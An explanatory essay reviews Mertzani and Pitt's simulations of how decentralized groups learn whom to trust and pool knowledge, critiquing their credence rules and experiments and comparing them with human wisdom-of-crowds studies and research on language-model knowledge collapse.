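# Asimina Mertzani and Jeremy Pitt on expertise, social influence and collective knowledge

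## What problem do Mertzani and Pitt study, and what theory do they start from?

Asimina Mertzani and Jeremy Pitt are engineers at Imperial College London who simulate groups that have to reach decisions with nobody in charge. Pitt is Professor of Intelligent and Self-Organising Systems and, according to Imperial College London's *Lab Members*, heads the lab where Mertzani did her doctoral research. She is now a postdoctoral researcher at Imperial. They work with the psychologist Andrzej Nowak, whose theory of social influence they implement in code, and with Tomasz Michalak, a computer scientist at the University of Warsaw. All of their evidence comes from simulations and proofs of concept, so a "member" of one of their groups is a small set of numbers and rules in a program.

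In *Epistemic Diversity and Explanatory Adequacy in Distributed Information Processing*, a 2022 workshop paper, Mertzani, Pitt and colleagues study networked groups of autonomous members that must produce one collective output without a central authority. They call such a group a distributed information processing unit, or DIP. Examples include a jury that must reach one verdict although its members have different impressions of the same witnesses, and a sensor network that must report one temperature from conflicting readings. Each member has only part of the knowledge, and what members know may conflict. Combining this knowledge into one result is called knowledge aggregation.

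The output can be a value, such as the temperature, or an explanation, which is harder. The group sees a result and has to work out which rules produced it. Mertzani and colleagues compare this to Plato's cave, where prisoners try to infer an object from its shadow on the wall.

Pitt and Mertzani care about aggregation because they think self-government depends on it. In *Self-governing systems*, Pitt, Mertzani and Ober (2025) include it among eight features that a self-governing group needs to last. The others include terms for joining and leaving and a way to settle disputes.

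In *Self-Governing Multi-Agent Systems*, a summer-school lecture, Pitt and Mertzani (2024) use a motivating example of a co-housing community with a common pool of resources and a policy for dividing it. The members are asked, "Is the distribution fair?" Their answers depend on which grounds for a larger share they recognise. The lecture takes eight such grounds from the philosopher Nicholas Rescher, and each member works with only some of them. One household may think first of need, because it knows that the couple upstairs are ill and heat their flat all day. Another may think of effort, because it knows who spent the spring repairing the boiler. Both households have a point, but the community still has to give a single yes or no answer.

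### Four ways to pool what a group knows

The easiest way to get an answer is to ask every household for a verdict and count the results. Pitt and Mertzani call this independent guess aggregation, and most people know it as the wisdom of crowds. Everyone can take part, but the households must not confer first. The method works because unrelated mistakes tend to cancel out in the count, whereas a mistake that half the building copied from one neighbour does not.

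The majority can also be wrong. The Marquis de Condorcet's jury theorem, from 1785, shows that its accuracy depends on how likely each voter is to be right. If 101 people vote independently and each has a 60% chance of being right, the majority is right about 98% of the time. That falls to about 2% if each has a 40% chance. When voters are more likely to be wrong than right, adding more of them makes the majority even less likely to be right.

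Suppose instead that the community appoints a few residents who understand the accounts and lets them decide among themselves. This makes the most of expertise, but Pitt and Mertzani count four things against it: it is relatively expensive, it shuts most people out, it involves no social interaction and it may end in groupthink. (By "no social interaction" they must mean none with the other residents, since the experts do talk to each other, and groupthink requires that they do.)

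The third option is formal deliberation, in this case a house meeting run by rules of order. More people take part than on a panel, and they can try to persuade one another. The drawback given in the lecture is the time it takes.

The fourth method, relevant expertise aggregation, comes from Josiah Ober, a political scientist and classicist at Stanford University who has since worked with both researchers. In *Democracy's Wisdom*, Ober (2013) drew it from passages in Aristotle and from how classical Athens made its laws. He offers it as a middle way between counting independent guesses and deliberating. Voters judge the experts' reputations and arguments, so they need only minimal competence on the matter itself.

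In Pitt and Mertzani's version, several groups of experts, perhaps from different fields, each rank the available options, and everyone else then expresses a preference among the rankings. In the co-housing case, the residents who keep the accounts and those who look after the sick might rank the possible policies differently, and the whole community would choose between the two rankings. Pitt and Mertzani say the method includes people and balances majority preference against expert judgement, but is relatively expensive and slow.

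These ratings are judgements, and the lecture gives no measurements to support them. They mainly show what the two researchers want, which is a method that allows for participation, relevant expertise and social interaction together. It should be acceptably accurate, use an acceptable amount of resources, handle different kinds of question, and adapt as people and their expertise change.

That last requirement is awkward for both methods that rely on experts. Somebody has to say who the experts are, and the list goes out of date when, for example, the resident who understood the boiler moves out or the community replaces the boiler. A plain vote avoids this problem, but only by giving every member the same weight, whether or not they have read the accounts. Mertzani and Pitt look for a process in which members keep working out for themselves whom to listen to, and they turn to Nowak for it.

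### Nowak's theory: people look for someone to influence them

Most research on social influence is about how a persuader, such as an advertiser or a politician, overcomes an audience's resistance or indifference. This makes influence look much like control. Models based on this view start with someone who holds an opinion and trace how it spreads. The people who receive the opinion accept or resist it, and do little else.

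The Regulatory Theory of Social Influence (RTSI), which Nowak and his colleagues set out in 2019, focuses on the person being influenced, called the target. The person who influences is called the source. According to the theory, targets look for sources. They watch what others think and do, choose whom to consult, and keep control of the process. Sources also look for targets to persuade.

Targets do this to save effort. Working out whether a year's heating was shared fairly might take an evening with the accounts, while asking a neighbour who has already done so takes five minutes. If the neighbour is good at it, the neighbour's answer may also be better than the one the target would have reached alone. The target can delegate the gathering of information, the thinking, or both. In Nowak's account, trust, coherence, the importance of the issue and the target's own expertise together determine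 whom a target asks and how abstract an answer the target wants.

The theory's other distinctive proposition is that people can pass on processing rules as well as opinions. A processing rule is a rule for turning information into a judgement. The neighbour might pass on the opinion that "the split is unfair", or the rule "look at who was ill before you look at equal shares". The opinion settles one question, but the target can use the rule to judge next year's split unaided and can pass it on to somebody else.

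Mertzani and colleagues say they need both propositions. Experts can emerge without anyone appointing them because the targets of influence search for sources, and what the experts know can spread through the group because people pass rules to each other.

Nowak's theory is in tension with the first of the four methods, the wisdom of crowds, which requires people not to influence one another. In Nowak's theory they do so all the time. If every household asks the same neighbour, the community saves a lot of effort and reaches agreement, but everyone adopts that neighbour's mistakes. Pitt and Mertzani acknowledge this when they list the theory's trade-offs, which include cognitive efficiency against the quality of the outcome and coherence against diversity. The theory in effect assumes that a group gains more from choosing its sources well than it loses by giving up independence, but this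 is not guaranteed. It depends on how well targets choose their sources and whether they notice when a source is no longer worth asking.

Mertzani and colleagues write that their approach requires good intentions on both sides, meaning that the source must not manipulate the target and the target must learn critically. The members in their simulations are always willing to ask, answer and take in what they hear.

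### How a simulated member learns whom to trust

To put the theory into a program, the researchers give each member two kinds of number. Credence measures how much the member trusts a particular neighbour, so each member has one credence for each neighbour. Self-confidence is a single number that measures how much the member trusts its own knowledge. Both change with experience.

The simulation runs in rounds called epochs. In the 2022 workshop paper, the group has 100 members, and the program picks half of them at random to take part in each epoch. Each participating member forms an answer from the rules it already has. It then looks for a source among its neighbours, in order of credence, and compares the source's knowledge with its own. If the source's knowledge is better, the member adopts one or more of the source's rules; otherwise it relies on itself. Afterwards it adjusts its credence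 in that neighbour and its self-confidence, and the program combines all the participants' answers into the group's answer.

In this version of the problem, a member's knowledge is a set of rules with weights that add up to 1, and the environment has its own true set. The program defines "better" using cosine similarity, which treats each set of weights as an arrow and measures how closely two arrows point in the same direction. The similarity is 1 when the arrows point in exactly the same direction and 0 when the sets have no rule in common.

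In a small made-up case, three rules really operate, with weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. A member who knows only the first rule gives it a weight of 1 and scores 0.811. Its neighbour knows the first two, weights them equally and scores 0.918. The neighbour's knowledge is better, so the member asks the neighbour.

The group's answer is the average weight of each rule across the participants, rescaled to add up to 1. If these two were the only participants and pooled what they started with, the result would be 0.75, 0.25 and 0, which scores 0.923, slightly closer to the truth than either of them managed alone. This improvement is the basic case for pooling. But averaging cannot produce the third rule, because neither of them knows it.

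The comparison relies on the generous assumption that members can learn exactly whose answer is closer to the true rules without seeing those rules. The program measures a member's knowledge and its neighbour's against the rules and gives the member the result. Mertzani and colleagues describe this as feedback from the environment, which is reasonable for a sensor network that somebody can later check against a good thermometer, but a co-housing community arguing about fairness has no such score.

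After the comparison comes the update. When the neighbour's knowledge scored higher:

- new credence = old credence + 0.1 × (1 − old credence)
- new self-confidence = old self-confidence − 0.1 × old self-confidence

When the member's own knowledge scored higher, self-confidence rises by a tenth of its distance to 1 and credence in that neighbour falls by a tenth of its value, while a tie leaves both unchanged.

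Every member starts with a self-confidence of 0.5. The paper gives no starting figure for credence, but a member trusts all its neighbours equally at first, so this example assumes 0.5 for credence too. After one useful answer from a neighbour, credence in that neighbour rises to 0.55 and self-confidence falls to 0.45. After a second useful answer from the same neighbour, they are 0.595 and 0.405. Both change by less each time, and credence never reaches 1.

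Ten useful answers in a row raise credence to about 0.83. One poor answer then lowers it to about 0.74, and the neighbour needs four more good ones to recover. Under this rule, a high reputation is slow to build and quick to damage. The reverse is true of a low one. At a credence of 0.1, a success adds 0.09 and a failure subtracts only 0.01.

Each update keeps nine tenths of the member's old credence in a neighbour and adds a tenth only if the neighbour won the comparison. Credence is therefore a running average of how often the neighbour has recently known better than the member asking, and the weight of any one consultation halves after about seven more. Self-confidence is the same kind of average of how often the member itself knew better, taken over everyone it has consulted.

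The rule doesn't account for how much better a neighbour is, so one who is barely better earns as much credence as one who is far better. It also makes self-confidence a measure of a member's standing among their neighbours, which can differ a good deal from how much they know. A well-informed member surrounded by even better-informed ones will end up with very little self-confidence.

Credence also changes only when a member consults the neighbour. A neighbour who has slipped down the list may have learned a great deal since, but their credence stays low until the member asks them again. The answers to both questions that the researchers study in their simulations depend on this. In a 2023 article in the journal *Artificial Life*, they examine whether the right experts emerge, and in the 2022 workshop experiments, they examine when a group's knowledge improves and when it gets stuck.

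Members can consult only those they are linked to, so the pattern of links also matters. The 2022 paper uses a Klemm-Eguíluz network, which the program grows from a small core of "active" members, all linked to one another. Newcomers link to active members with a probability of 0.75, and otherwise to inactive ones. As newcomers become active, they replace randomly chosen active members.

The resulting network has tight local clusters, in which a member's neighbours tend to be neighbours of each other, and short paths between any two members. Most members have few links, but a small number have very many. Mertzani and colleagues chose it because many real networks have all these properties. However, it gives well-connected members an advantage from the start, because each neighbour is another chance of being asked, regardless of what the member knows.

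## Do the right experts emerge when members choose whom to follow?

Being consulted often is not proof of expertise if well-connected members get asked more regardless of what they know. *Expertise, Social Influence, and Knowledge Aggregation in Distributed Information Processing*, which Mertzani, Pitt, Nowak and Michalak published in *Artificial Life* in 2023, is the main study of whether members who are consulted more also know more. They built a simulator called SMARTSIS, in which members follow Nowak's theory of social influence to decide whether a shared pool has been divided fairly.

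### How the simulated group judges fairness

The scenario is a linear public goods game. In the textbook version, each player chooses how much to contribute to a common pool, which grows by a fixed factor and is then shared equally. The group does best when everyone contributes, but each player does better by holding back and still taking a share of what others contribute. The four researchers replace the equal share with a policy, and the members must answer the question "Is the distribution fair?"

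The policy lists grounds for a larger share and gives each a weight. Rescher called such grounds legitimate claims. He argued that none of the principles of justice people had proposed, such as equality, need, effort and productive contribution, is enough alone, so a fair distribution has to weigh several kinds of claim. SMARTSIS has eight claims, and each member knows only some of them. Members also have values that affect their judgement, so two who know the same claims can still disagree.

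A round in Pitt and Mertzani's lecture runs much as it does in the workshop paper, with two differences. Members judge how the policy has divided the pool, and they make their comparison and update their numbers after the program has formed the collective decision.

Suppose the co-housing community's policy gives most weight to need and a little to effort. A household that knows only about effort judges the split unfair because the neighbour who repaired the boiler got less than the ill couple. It then asks another household, which knows about need and thinks the split is fair.

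In the basic setting, called RTSI after the theory, members exchange only opinions, so the first household just hears "fair". In the other setting, RTSI+, they also exchange processing rules, so the household can learn that need counts.

### Specialists emerge, but they don't last

The first experiment tested whether specialists would emerge, and they did. Members came to consult some members more than others, though they still asked non-specialists from time to time. Specialists probably emerge through a feedback loop in which a member whose advice works out gains credence, so its neighbours ask it sooner next time. Members probably still ask non-specialists partly because they can consult only those they are linked to, and not everyone is linked to a specialist.

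In their 2022 workshop paper, Mertzani and colleagues credit only the last person asked when a question passes along a chain. If Ana asks Ben and Ben asks Carla, Carla is the specialist. This stops Ben from becoming a specialist just by knowing whom to ask, although that is a useful skill too.

The second experiment tested whether rules spread. With RTSI+, the specialists came to agree on which rules to use, but both the rules and the specialists changed over time. Pitt and Mertzani call this "divergence of expertise", and it fits what they wanted, a method that adapts.

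But turnover is a good sign only if it follows a change in what the group needs to know. The specialists should change when the policy shifts from effort to need, for example. Without such a change, turnover might mean that specialist status drifts between members without good reason. To tell which is happening, one would have to hold the policy and the population fixed and see whether the specialists still change.

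The third experiment measured how members divide the work and found that the division follows Price's law. Derek de Solla Price, a historian of science, proposed that half of the papers in a field come from the square root of the number of authors. In a group of 100 members, 10 would do half the work, each doing nine times as much on average as each of the others. The share of members who do half the work shrinks as the group grows, from 10% in a group of 100 to 1% in a group of 10,000.

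Price's law describes how unequal the work is, but not whether the busiest members are the best ones. Even if everyone picked a neighbour at random, the uneven spread of links would concentrate the work to some extent. Running the simulation with credence switched off would be a useful check. If the work still followed Price's law, the result would be evidence about the network, not about expertise.

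### Eight criteria in four pairs

The researchers evaluate their method by eight criteria, which form four pairs of conflicting drivers. A group that pushes hard for one side of a pair will tend to lose some of the other. The results in Pitt and Mertzani's lecture suggest the following pairs:

| Drivers in conflict | What happened in the simulations |
|---|---|
| Expertise and participation | Members identified experts, but others still had a chance to take part |
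| Stability and flexibility | The experts' rules differed little from each other, but members occasionally listened to non-experts |
| Diversity and coherence | The population supported different rules, but agreed on who the experts were, and the experts agreed with each other |
| Accuracy and economy | Members left decisions to experts, and saved themselves the computation |

The claim is that social influence of the kind Nowak describes keeps these drivers in balance. The simulations support a weaker claim, that neither side of a pair disappears. A group would fail this test if it ended up with a single permanent oracle or if nobody ever listened to anyone.

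"Balance" should mean more than some participation, though. If members consulted non-experts once in a thousand rounds, non-experts would still participate, but few people would call that balanced. The criteria need thresholds, chosen in advance, for how much of each driver is enough. The evidence for stability has a further problem, because it shows only that the experts' rules are similar to each other at one moment, and the second experiment found that those rules change.

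Accuracy is the weakest of the eight. The evidence for it is that members delegate to experts, but delegation improves accuracy only if the experts are more accurate, which is the point in question.

### What can "effective" mean for a question about fairness?

Pitt and Mertzani define effective performance as acceptable accuracy for an acceptable cost. The cost is easy enough to measure, for example by counting how many judgements members work out for themselves. Accuracy can only be measured against a right answer, and the fairness question has none, unlike the workshop paper's problem.

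Some facts are relevant to the judgement, such as the illness of the couple upstairs and the weight the policy gives to need. A specialist who knows more of these facts can help the others judge better. But two members who know all the facts and all eight claims can still weigh the claims differently without either making a mistake that the program could detect.

In the lecture's outline of a round, members compare their judgements after the group has decided and before they update, which suggests that they compare them with the collective decision. If so, a member gains credence by giving answers that the group then adopts.

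Becker (2018) distinguishes estimation from coordination in the doctoral dissertation *The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds*. When people estimate something, such as the number of sweets in a jar, the accuracy of one person's answer doesn't depend on what the others say. When they coordinate, as they do when they settle on a common word for something, the value of a choice depends on how many others make it. Scoring members against the group's own decision would turn the fairness question into a coordination problem, and the "experts" would be the members best at anticipating or leading the consensus.

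Someone who can find an answer that most households accept helps the community, which has to live with its decision. But this ability is different from knowing more, and a group could score very well on it while overlooking need altogether.

### When the person in the middle is wrong

When a question has a right answer, experiments with people can show how concentrated influence affects a group. In *The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*, Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017) had participants estimate quantities from pictures, such as the calories in a meal or the percentage of people in a crowd wearing hats. Each participant answered alone, then twice saw the average answer of their network neighbours and could revise their own. Participants earned more money for more accurate answers.

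There were 1,360 participants. In each of 13 trials, one group of 40 formed a decentralized network, in which everyone had four neighbours. Another group of 40 formed a star, in which one randomly chosen person was linked to all the others, who were not linked to each other. The remaining 320 people revised their answers without seeing anyone else's.

In the decentralized networks, seeing the average of others' answers made groups more accurate. Becker reports that the average individual error fell by 23% and the error of the group's mean by 10%, even though the spread of answers shrank by 43%. The group's mean did not improve significantly when people revised their answers alone. This benefit from social influence contradicts the simple version of the wisdom of crowds, in which people must not confer.

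The improvement came from people who were closer to the truth and changed their answers less, so the others' estimates moved towards theirs. Self-confidence could have the same effect in Mertzani and Pitt's models, provided it rises and falls with actual accuracy.

In the star networks, the effect of influence depended on the central person's first answer. The error of the group's mean fell by 43% when that answer pulled the group towards the truth and rose by 19% when it pulled the group away. Over all the trials, influence did not reliably improve the group's accuracy. A central person can also pull the group towards the truth while being less accurate than the group. If the truth is 100 and the group's mean is 90, a central person who says 120 is further off but still moves the mean in the right direction.

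Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalysed four datasets with 2,885 participants and found that the effect of social influence depends not only on the network's shape but also on how the group's first estimates are distributed.

A star network concentrates influence much more than Price's law does. Becker and colleagues found that most participants, on their first revision, kept an average weight of about 0.63 on their own answer and gave the rest to what they saw. With those weights, the central person in a star accounts for about 38% of the group's average after one revision. Under Price's law with 100 members, each of the top ten accounts for about 5% of the work. If those ten make unrelated mistakes, many of the mistakes will still cancel out. If the work is spread evenly within the top ten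 and within the other ninety, an average weighted by each member's share of the work cancels errors about as well as an equal vote among 36 independent people.

### Does a track record fix this?

Mertzani and Pitt could reply that Becker and colleagues' star experiment put people in the centre at random, whereas members of SMARTSIS earn that position and can lose it. A member who keeps moving its neighbours away from the right answer should lose credence, and the neighbours should start asking someone else.

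I think this reply is right as far as it goes, but it assumes that someone who did well before will do well again.

In the star experiment, Becker and colleagues found that participants' accuracy on one question barely predicted their accuracy on another, with average correlations of only 0.042 for questions about counts and 0.029 for questions about percentages. At 0.042, a record of ten earlier answers would have a correlation of about 0.11 with accuracy on the next question, and even an endless record would not get much above 0.2. Past accuracy would therefore have given participants almost no basis for adjusting their credence in one another.

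The closest human test of earned influence used a task where people's past accuracy does help others decide whom to follow. In *Adaptive social networks promote the wisdom of crowds*, Almaatouq, Noriega-Campero and colleagues (2020) put people in groups of 12 and asked them to estimate the correlation in a scatter plot over 20 rounds. Everyone's plot had the same true correlation, but some people got clearer plots than others, and nobody knew whose were clearer. Each person's plot quality stayed the same for ten rounds, then the experimenters reshuffled it.

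In the first of two experiments, with 719 participants, some groups had fixed networks and others could choose up to three people to follow after seeing how everyone had scored. Choosing whom to follow cut the group's error by 18% overall, and by 40% in the later rounds of each half, once people had had time to find good sources. After the information was reshuffled, the networks became slightly less centralized while people searched again, and then adapted to the new distribution. This closely matches Mertzani and Pitt's hope that specialists will emerge and that the group will replace them when they stop being useful.

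The second experiment, with 702 participants, varied the feedback. When people saw everyone's scores, the correlation between a person's performance and their number of followers was 0.62. It fell to 0.3 when people saw only their own scores, and to 0.2 when they saw none. In a simulation of the same process, Almaatouq and colleagues added noise to the scores, and the advantage of choosing whom to follow shrank until the group did no better than the average of independent guesses.

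Credence can therefore address the problem raised by the star experiment when expertise lasts for a while and members get reliable scores. A sensor network may meet both conditions. On the fairness question, knowledge of the eight claims may well last, but members have no independent score. The group's own decision is a poor substitute because the specialists have already influenced it.

The specialists' agreement makes this worse. They use the same rules, so they will tend to make the same mistakes, whereas ten people whose mistakes were unrelated would be fairly safe to rely on. The specialists also make half of the judgements, so if all ten in the co-housing community leave out need, the collective decision moves in their direction. Comparison with that decision then raises their credence, and the household that knows the couple upstairs are ill may lose credence for saying so.

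## When does a group's knowledge improve, and when does it stagnate or fragment?

The problem in the 2022 workshop paper has a right answer, unlike the fairness question, so its simulations can show whether a group is getting closer to it. Mertzani and colleagues give the environment eight processing rules, and the group's members have to work out what the rules are and how much each one counts.

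A co-housing community would face this kind of problem if it wanted to know why its heating bill was so high. The bill depends on the weather, the age of the boiler and how many people are home during the day. Each household knows about some of these causes and has a rough idea of how much each one matters, and the community needs a single account of all of them.

### How the experiments work

A standard run lasts 5,000 epochs, and half of the 100 members take part in each epoch. Members start with some of the rules and give them random weights. In most conditions, ten members leave every 300 epochs and ten newcomers replace them. If the program picks who leaves at random, only about 19 of the original 100 members remain at the end.

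Members can copy rules from each other but can't discover them, so only a newcomer can bring in a rule that nobody in the group knows. The conditions differ mainly in what newcomers know. Each condition also has two versions, one in which a source passes on only the rule it gives the most weight and one in which it passes on everything it knows.

The program scores an explanation by its cosine similarity to the true weights. It multiplies each of a member's weights by the true weight of the same rule and adds up the results. It then divides this sum by the lengths of the two sets of weights, where the length is the square root of the sum of the squared weights:

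- similarity = Σ(aᵢ × bᵢ) / (√Σaᵢ² × √Σbᵢ²)

If all eight rules count equally, each has a true weight of 0.125. A member who knows one rule gives it a weight of 1. Dividing the sum, 0.125, by the product of the lengths, 1 and 0.354, gives a score of 0.35. A member who weights its rules equally scores the square root of the share of the rules it knows, which is 0.5 for two rules, 0.71 for four and 1 for all eight.

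The program uses the same formula to compare members with each other, and epistemic diversity is high when their average similarity is low.

### What happened in each condition

Mertzani and colleagues sort the results into three states. In stagnation, the group's members stop learning. In incongruence, their knowledge keeps becoming more alike and then less alike. In diversity, they know different things and learn from one another.

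| Condition | What newcomers know | State of the group's knowledge | Adequate explanation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static | There are no newcomers | Stagnation | No |
| Dynamic | Any of the eight rules | Incongruence | At times |
| Restart | One new rule or nothing, until all eight have arrived; then any of the eight | Diversity | Yes |
| Iterate | Only the newest rule | Stagnation | No |
| Rapid addition | Any of the rules so far, plus a new one, every 300 epochs | Incongruence | At times |
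| Slow addition | The same, every 480 epochs | Diversity | Yes |

The table's classifications are the same for both ways of sharing. Mertzani and colleagues set no numerical boundaries between the three states, so the classifications rest on their reading of the curves. They also don't report final scores or the number of runs, which makes it hard to tell how large or reliable the differences are.

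### Why members stop learning

In the "iterate" condition, each member knows at most one rule. A household that knows only about the boiler and a household that knows only about the weather both score 0.35. Members ask a neighbour for rules only if the neighbour scores higher, so neither household asks the other, although both would rise to 0.5 if they shared their rules. Only members who know nothing ask, and they stop once they have learned one rule.

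The group's knowledge is fragmented in this condition because its members hold different pieces, which do not spread. Mertzani and colleagues conclude that members need to differ in what they know and to perceive that they differ. In their program, however, members can perceive only who scores higher. They cannot tell when a neighbour who is no better informed overall knows something they don't.

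The "static" groups are more puzzling, because their members know different numbers of rules from the start and should have plenty to teach each other. Mertzani and colleagues suggest that members keep returning to the neighbours they trusted early on, whether or not those neighbours still know more. This is hard to reconcile with the credence rule. Each disappointing consultation cuts credence by a tenth, so five of them lower a neighbour's credence from 0.83 to below the assumed starting value of 0.5. The average member of a static group takes part about 2,500 times, which should be more than enough for misplaced early trust to fade.

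Another explanation is possible when sources pass on only their top rule. In the algorithm as Mertzani and colleagues write it, credence depends on what a neighbour knows, regardless of what it passes on. Suppose a member knows two rules and a neighbour knows four. The member asks, receives the neighbour's top rule and now knows three. The neighbour still scores higher, so the member asks again and receives the same rule. It learns nothing, but its credence in the neighbour still rises. The member could repeat this for the rest of the run and never ask a better source further down its list.

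This fits the static groups with one-rule sharing, where the specialists led the whole group to promote a single rule. It doesn't explain why static groups also stagnate when sources share everything. The explanation may be in how a member merges a source's weights with its own, but Mertzani and colleagues give no formula for this.

### Stuck members can still form a well-informed group

Explanatory adequacy is supposed to measure the group's collective explanation, which is the average of the participants' weights. But Mertzani and colleagues plot the average of the members' individual scores, which can be very different from the collective explanation's score.

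In the "iterate" condition, the collective explanation can score much higher than the members do individually. If equal numbers of members held each of the eight rules, averaging would give every rule a weight of 0.125. The collective explanation would then score a perfect 1, while every member scored 0.35.

The simulated group is less evenly divided, because all the original members know the same rule. If ten random members leave each time, about 48 members still hold that rule when the eighth rule arrives, and between 5 and 10 hold each of the others. If the true weights are equal and every member knows one rule, the average of their knowledge would then score about 0.68, nearly twice any single member's score. Mertzani and colleagues judge the collective explanation in this condition inadequate, but the curves don't show whether they are right.

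Which score matters depends on the group's purpose. A sensor network needs only the pooled answer, so it may not matter that no single sensor could have produced it. In the co-housing community, each household decides when to turn its heating on, and it will keep making poor decisions if the full account exists only as an average.

### Does turnover help members learn?

"Dynamic" groups, like static ones, have all eight rules from the start, so newcomers don't bring in anything the group has never had. Dynamic groups still explain the environment better than static ones, at least some of the time. When sources share one rule, the group moves from one temporary consensus to another. When sources share everything, the specialists come to know much more than the others, who don't catch up.

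Turnover may help by changing whom members consult, since a member whose favourite source leaves has to ask somebody else. It may also raise the average score before anyone has learned anything. A newcomer who knows four rules and weights them equally scores 0.71, so if the existing members have drifted towards one or two rules, the average rises as soon as the newcomer arrives. Mertzani and colleagues don't report a run with turnover but no exchange of rules, which would show how much of the improvement comes from learning.

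The "restart" condition has a similar problem. The original members know only the first two rules, and at first each batch of newcomers brings at most one new rule. Members learn little then, because they see nobody worth asking. From epoch 2,100, newcomers can know any of the eight rules, and scores rise quickly. The specialists improve more than others. Mertzani and colleagues take this as a sign that the members whom the group credits with expertise are also better at absorbing new knowledge.

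From epoch 2,100 onwards, the program treats restart groups exactly as it treats dynamic ones. Every 300 epochs, ten random members leave and ten newcomers arrive with any of the eight rules. By the end, about two thirds of the members have joined this way. It is strange that restart groups count as diverse and adequate while dynamic groups count as incongruent and only sometimes adequate. A group's history may have a lasting effect, or a curve that climbs from a low start may simply look more like success than one that fluctuates around a similar level. Final scores and repeated runs would help to decide between these explanations.

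The comparison of rapid and slow addition gives a less clear practical lesson than it first seems to. Knowledge improves when new rules arrive every 480 epochs but only slightly when they arrive every 300, and the pattern was the same in runs of 10,000 epochs. Mertzani and colleagues explain that members in the rapid condition don't have time to absorb one rule before the next arrives. This explanation seems doubtful, because even in the rapid condition the average member takes part about 150 times between arrivals, and when sources share everything, one consultation can pass on all that a source knows.

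Slow addition also means that fewer people leave. Over 5,000 epochs, a rapid group replaces ten members 16 times and a slow group 10 times, leaving about 19 of the original members in the rapid group and 35 in the slow one. The slow groups may do better because they lose less knowledge. To separate the two explanations, the program would have to add rules at different speeds while members left at the same rate.

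In their 2024 lecture, Pitt and Mertzani state the result more broadly, saying that adding knowledge progressively lets a population develop the most accurate explanations. The workshop experiments support this only when knowledge is added slowly, and even then the cause is uncertain.

### Diversity, willingness to learn and good intentions

Mertzani and colleagues conclude from the experiments that a group needs diversity, members who are willing to learn, and good intentions from both sources and targets if it is to improve its own knowledge.

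Diversity has the most support, though some of that support is true by definition. If everybody knows the same rules, nobody has a rule to pass on. The "iterate" condition shows that diversity isn't sufficient and suggests a remedy. Members could ask a neighbour whether it knows a rule they lack, instead of whether it scores higher. The household that knows about the boiler would then ask the one that knows about the weather, and both would learn something. If this small change to the program ended the stagnation, the cause would be how members had chosen their sources.

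Every simulated member is willing to learn, so the experiments can't show how many unwilling members a group could tolerate. Mertzani and colleagues would like to add "obdurate" members who never ask, disruptive ones who break chains of communication, and "denialist" cliques whose members support each other and ignore evidence and argument.

These additions might not all be harmful. In Becker and colleagues' estimation experiments, groups benefited because their more accurate members were stubborn. Resisting influence helps a member keep accurate knowledge when its neighbours are worse informed, but it also stops a denialist clique from correcting its mistakes. A useful simulation would include both cases and vary how well members can tell which one they are in.

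Mertzani and colleagues also assume good intentions, but they warn that the members who know most could control what everyone else believes. A specialist might turn from a gatekeeper into a "knowledge dictator", and the group's expertise might degenerate into an oligarchy, which they call a "knowligarchy". They point out that specialists emerged under all the conditions, so the concentration of influence that a knowligarchy depends on was always present.

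No simulated specialist had interests of its own, so the experiments don't show how likely this is. But the algorithm suggests that the group would be poorly protected. Because credence depends on what a source knows, a source who knew six rules and deliberately passed on a misleading weight would still win the comparison, and its credence would rise. Each participant directly contributes only a fiftieth of the group's average, but a specialist can have far more influence through the members who copy it. This happened without any bad intent in the static groups that settled on a single rule.

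In their 2025 article on self-governing systems, Pitt and colleagues return to the danger. They list trustworthy gatekeepers among the features a lasting group needs, and they cite Robert Michels's "iron law of oligarchy", the claim that any organisation tends to end up controlled by a few people who run it for themselves. They don't test a defence against it. One possible defence is to base credence on whether a member's own score rises after it takes a source's advice. A specialist would then lose its reputation if it gave misleading advice or endlessly repeated the same rule.

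Even this defence requires members to score themselves against the true rules, which real groups can't do. The co-housing community can check whether its account of the heating bill predicts next month's bill, but a bad account may predict one mild month quite well. With feedback like that, members would sometimes replace good rules with bad ones.

### Do different language models keep each other from collapsing?

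Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, tested a related idea on real language models. Developers train these models on text from the internet, and more and more of that text comes from earlier models. A model trained repeatedly on its own output tends to get worse because it loses rare information and learns its own mistakes. Hodel and West asked whether several different models trained on their combined output would degrade less than a single model trained on its own output.

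Hodel and West used small models of about 125 million parameters each, from two families, OPT and GPT-2. They trained either one model on a fixed set of 800,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) of Wikipedia text, or 2, 4 or 16 models on separate, equal parts of it. Each model in the 16-model group therefore got only 50,000 tokens. The models then generated new text, which Hodel and West pooled, shuffled and redistributed as the next round's training data. They repeated this for ten rounds.

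After each round, they measured every model's perplexity on the same real Wikipedia text. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely options a model is choosing between for the next token, so lower is better. A group's score was the average over its models.

Averaged over all the rounds so far, a single model performed best for the first three rounds with OPT and the first two with GPT-2, then fell behind. Over the full ten rounds, a group of four did best in both families. The group of 16 started out worst because each model had seen so little text, but it improved over time. With larger models of about 350 million parameters, single models deteriorated more sharply, and the best group size after ten rounds rose from 4 to 16.

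Hodel and West also replaced a tenth of the generated text with real text in each round. This helped the single model most and narrowed the gaps, but the best number of models still rose with the number of rounds, much as it had without the real text.

They ran the kind of control that the workshop experiments lack. Two copies of the same model, both trained on the full text, still declined, so having more models isn't enough if they are alike. Pairing an OPT model with a GPT-2 model worked better than pairing two from the same family, which is fairly good evidence that differences between models account for part of the benefit.

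Hodel and West's different models helped each other, but the members of the "iterate" groups did not. The likely reason is that the models learn from the pool. Each language model trains on a sample of what all the models produced, including models that perform worse than it does, without having to choose which model to learn from. In the "iterate" groups, two members who each know a different single rule tie at 0.35, so neither learns from the other. Both would learn from the average of their two rules, which scores 0.5.

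This challenges an approach built on Nowak's theory, in which choosing a source is the central step. Choosing saves effort and keeps out bad advice, but a member who listens only to better-informed neighbours misses what the others know. Pooling also has a drawback. Hodel and West found that the spread of their models' scores narrowed over the ten rounds in every group, a sign that the models were becoming more alike. Without new material a group gradually loses its diversity, so newcomers like those in Mertzani and Pitt's simulations would be useful.

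Hodel and West's comparison of model sizes stops at about 350 million parameters, far below the trillions they estimate current commercial models have. They also measured perplexity on Wikipedia text, which reflects how well a model predicts, not the shrinking range of ideas that "knowledge collapse" refers to. In *Epistemic Diversity and Knowledge Collapse in Large Language Models* (2025), Wright and colleagues measured the variety of models' output more directly and found that newer models are more varied than older ones but still less varied than a web search.

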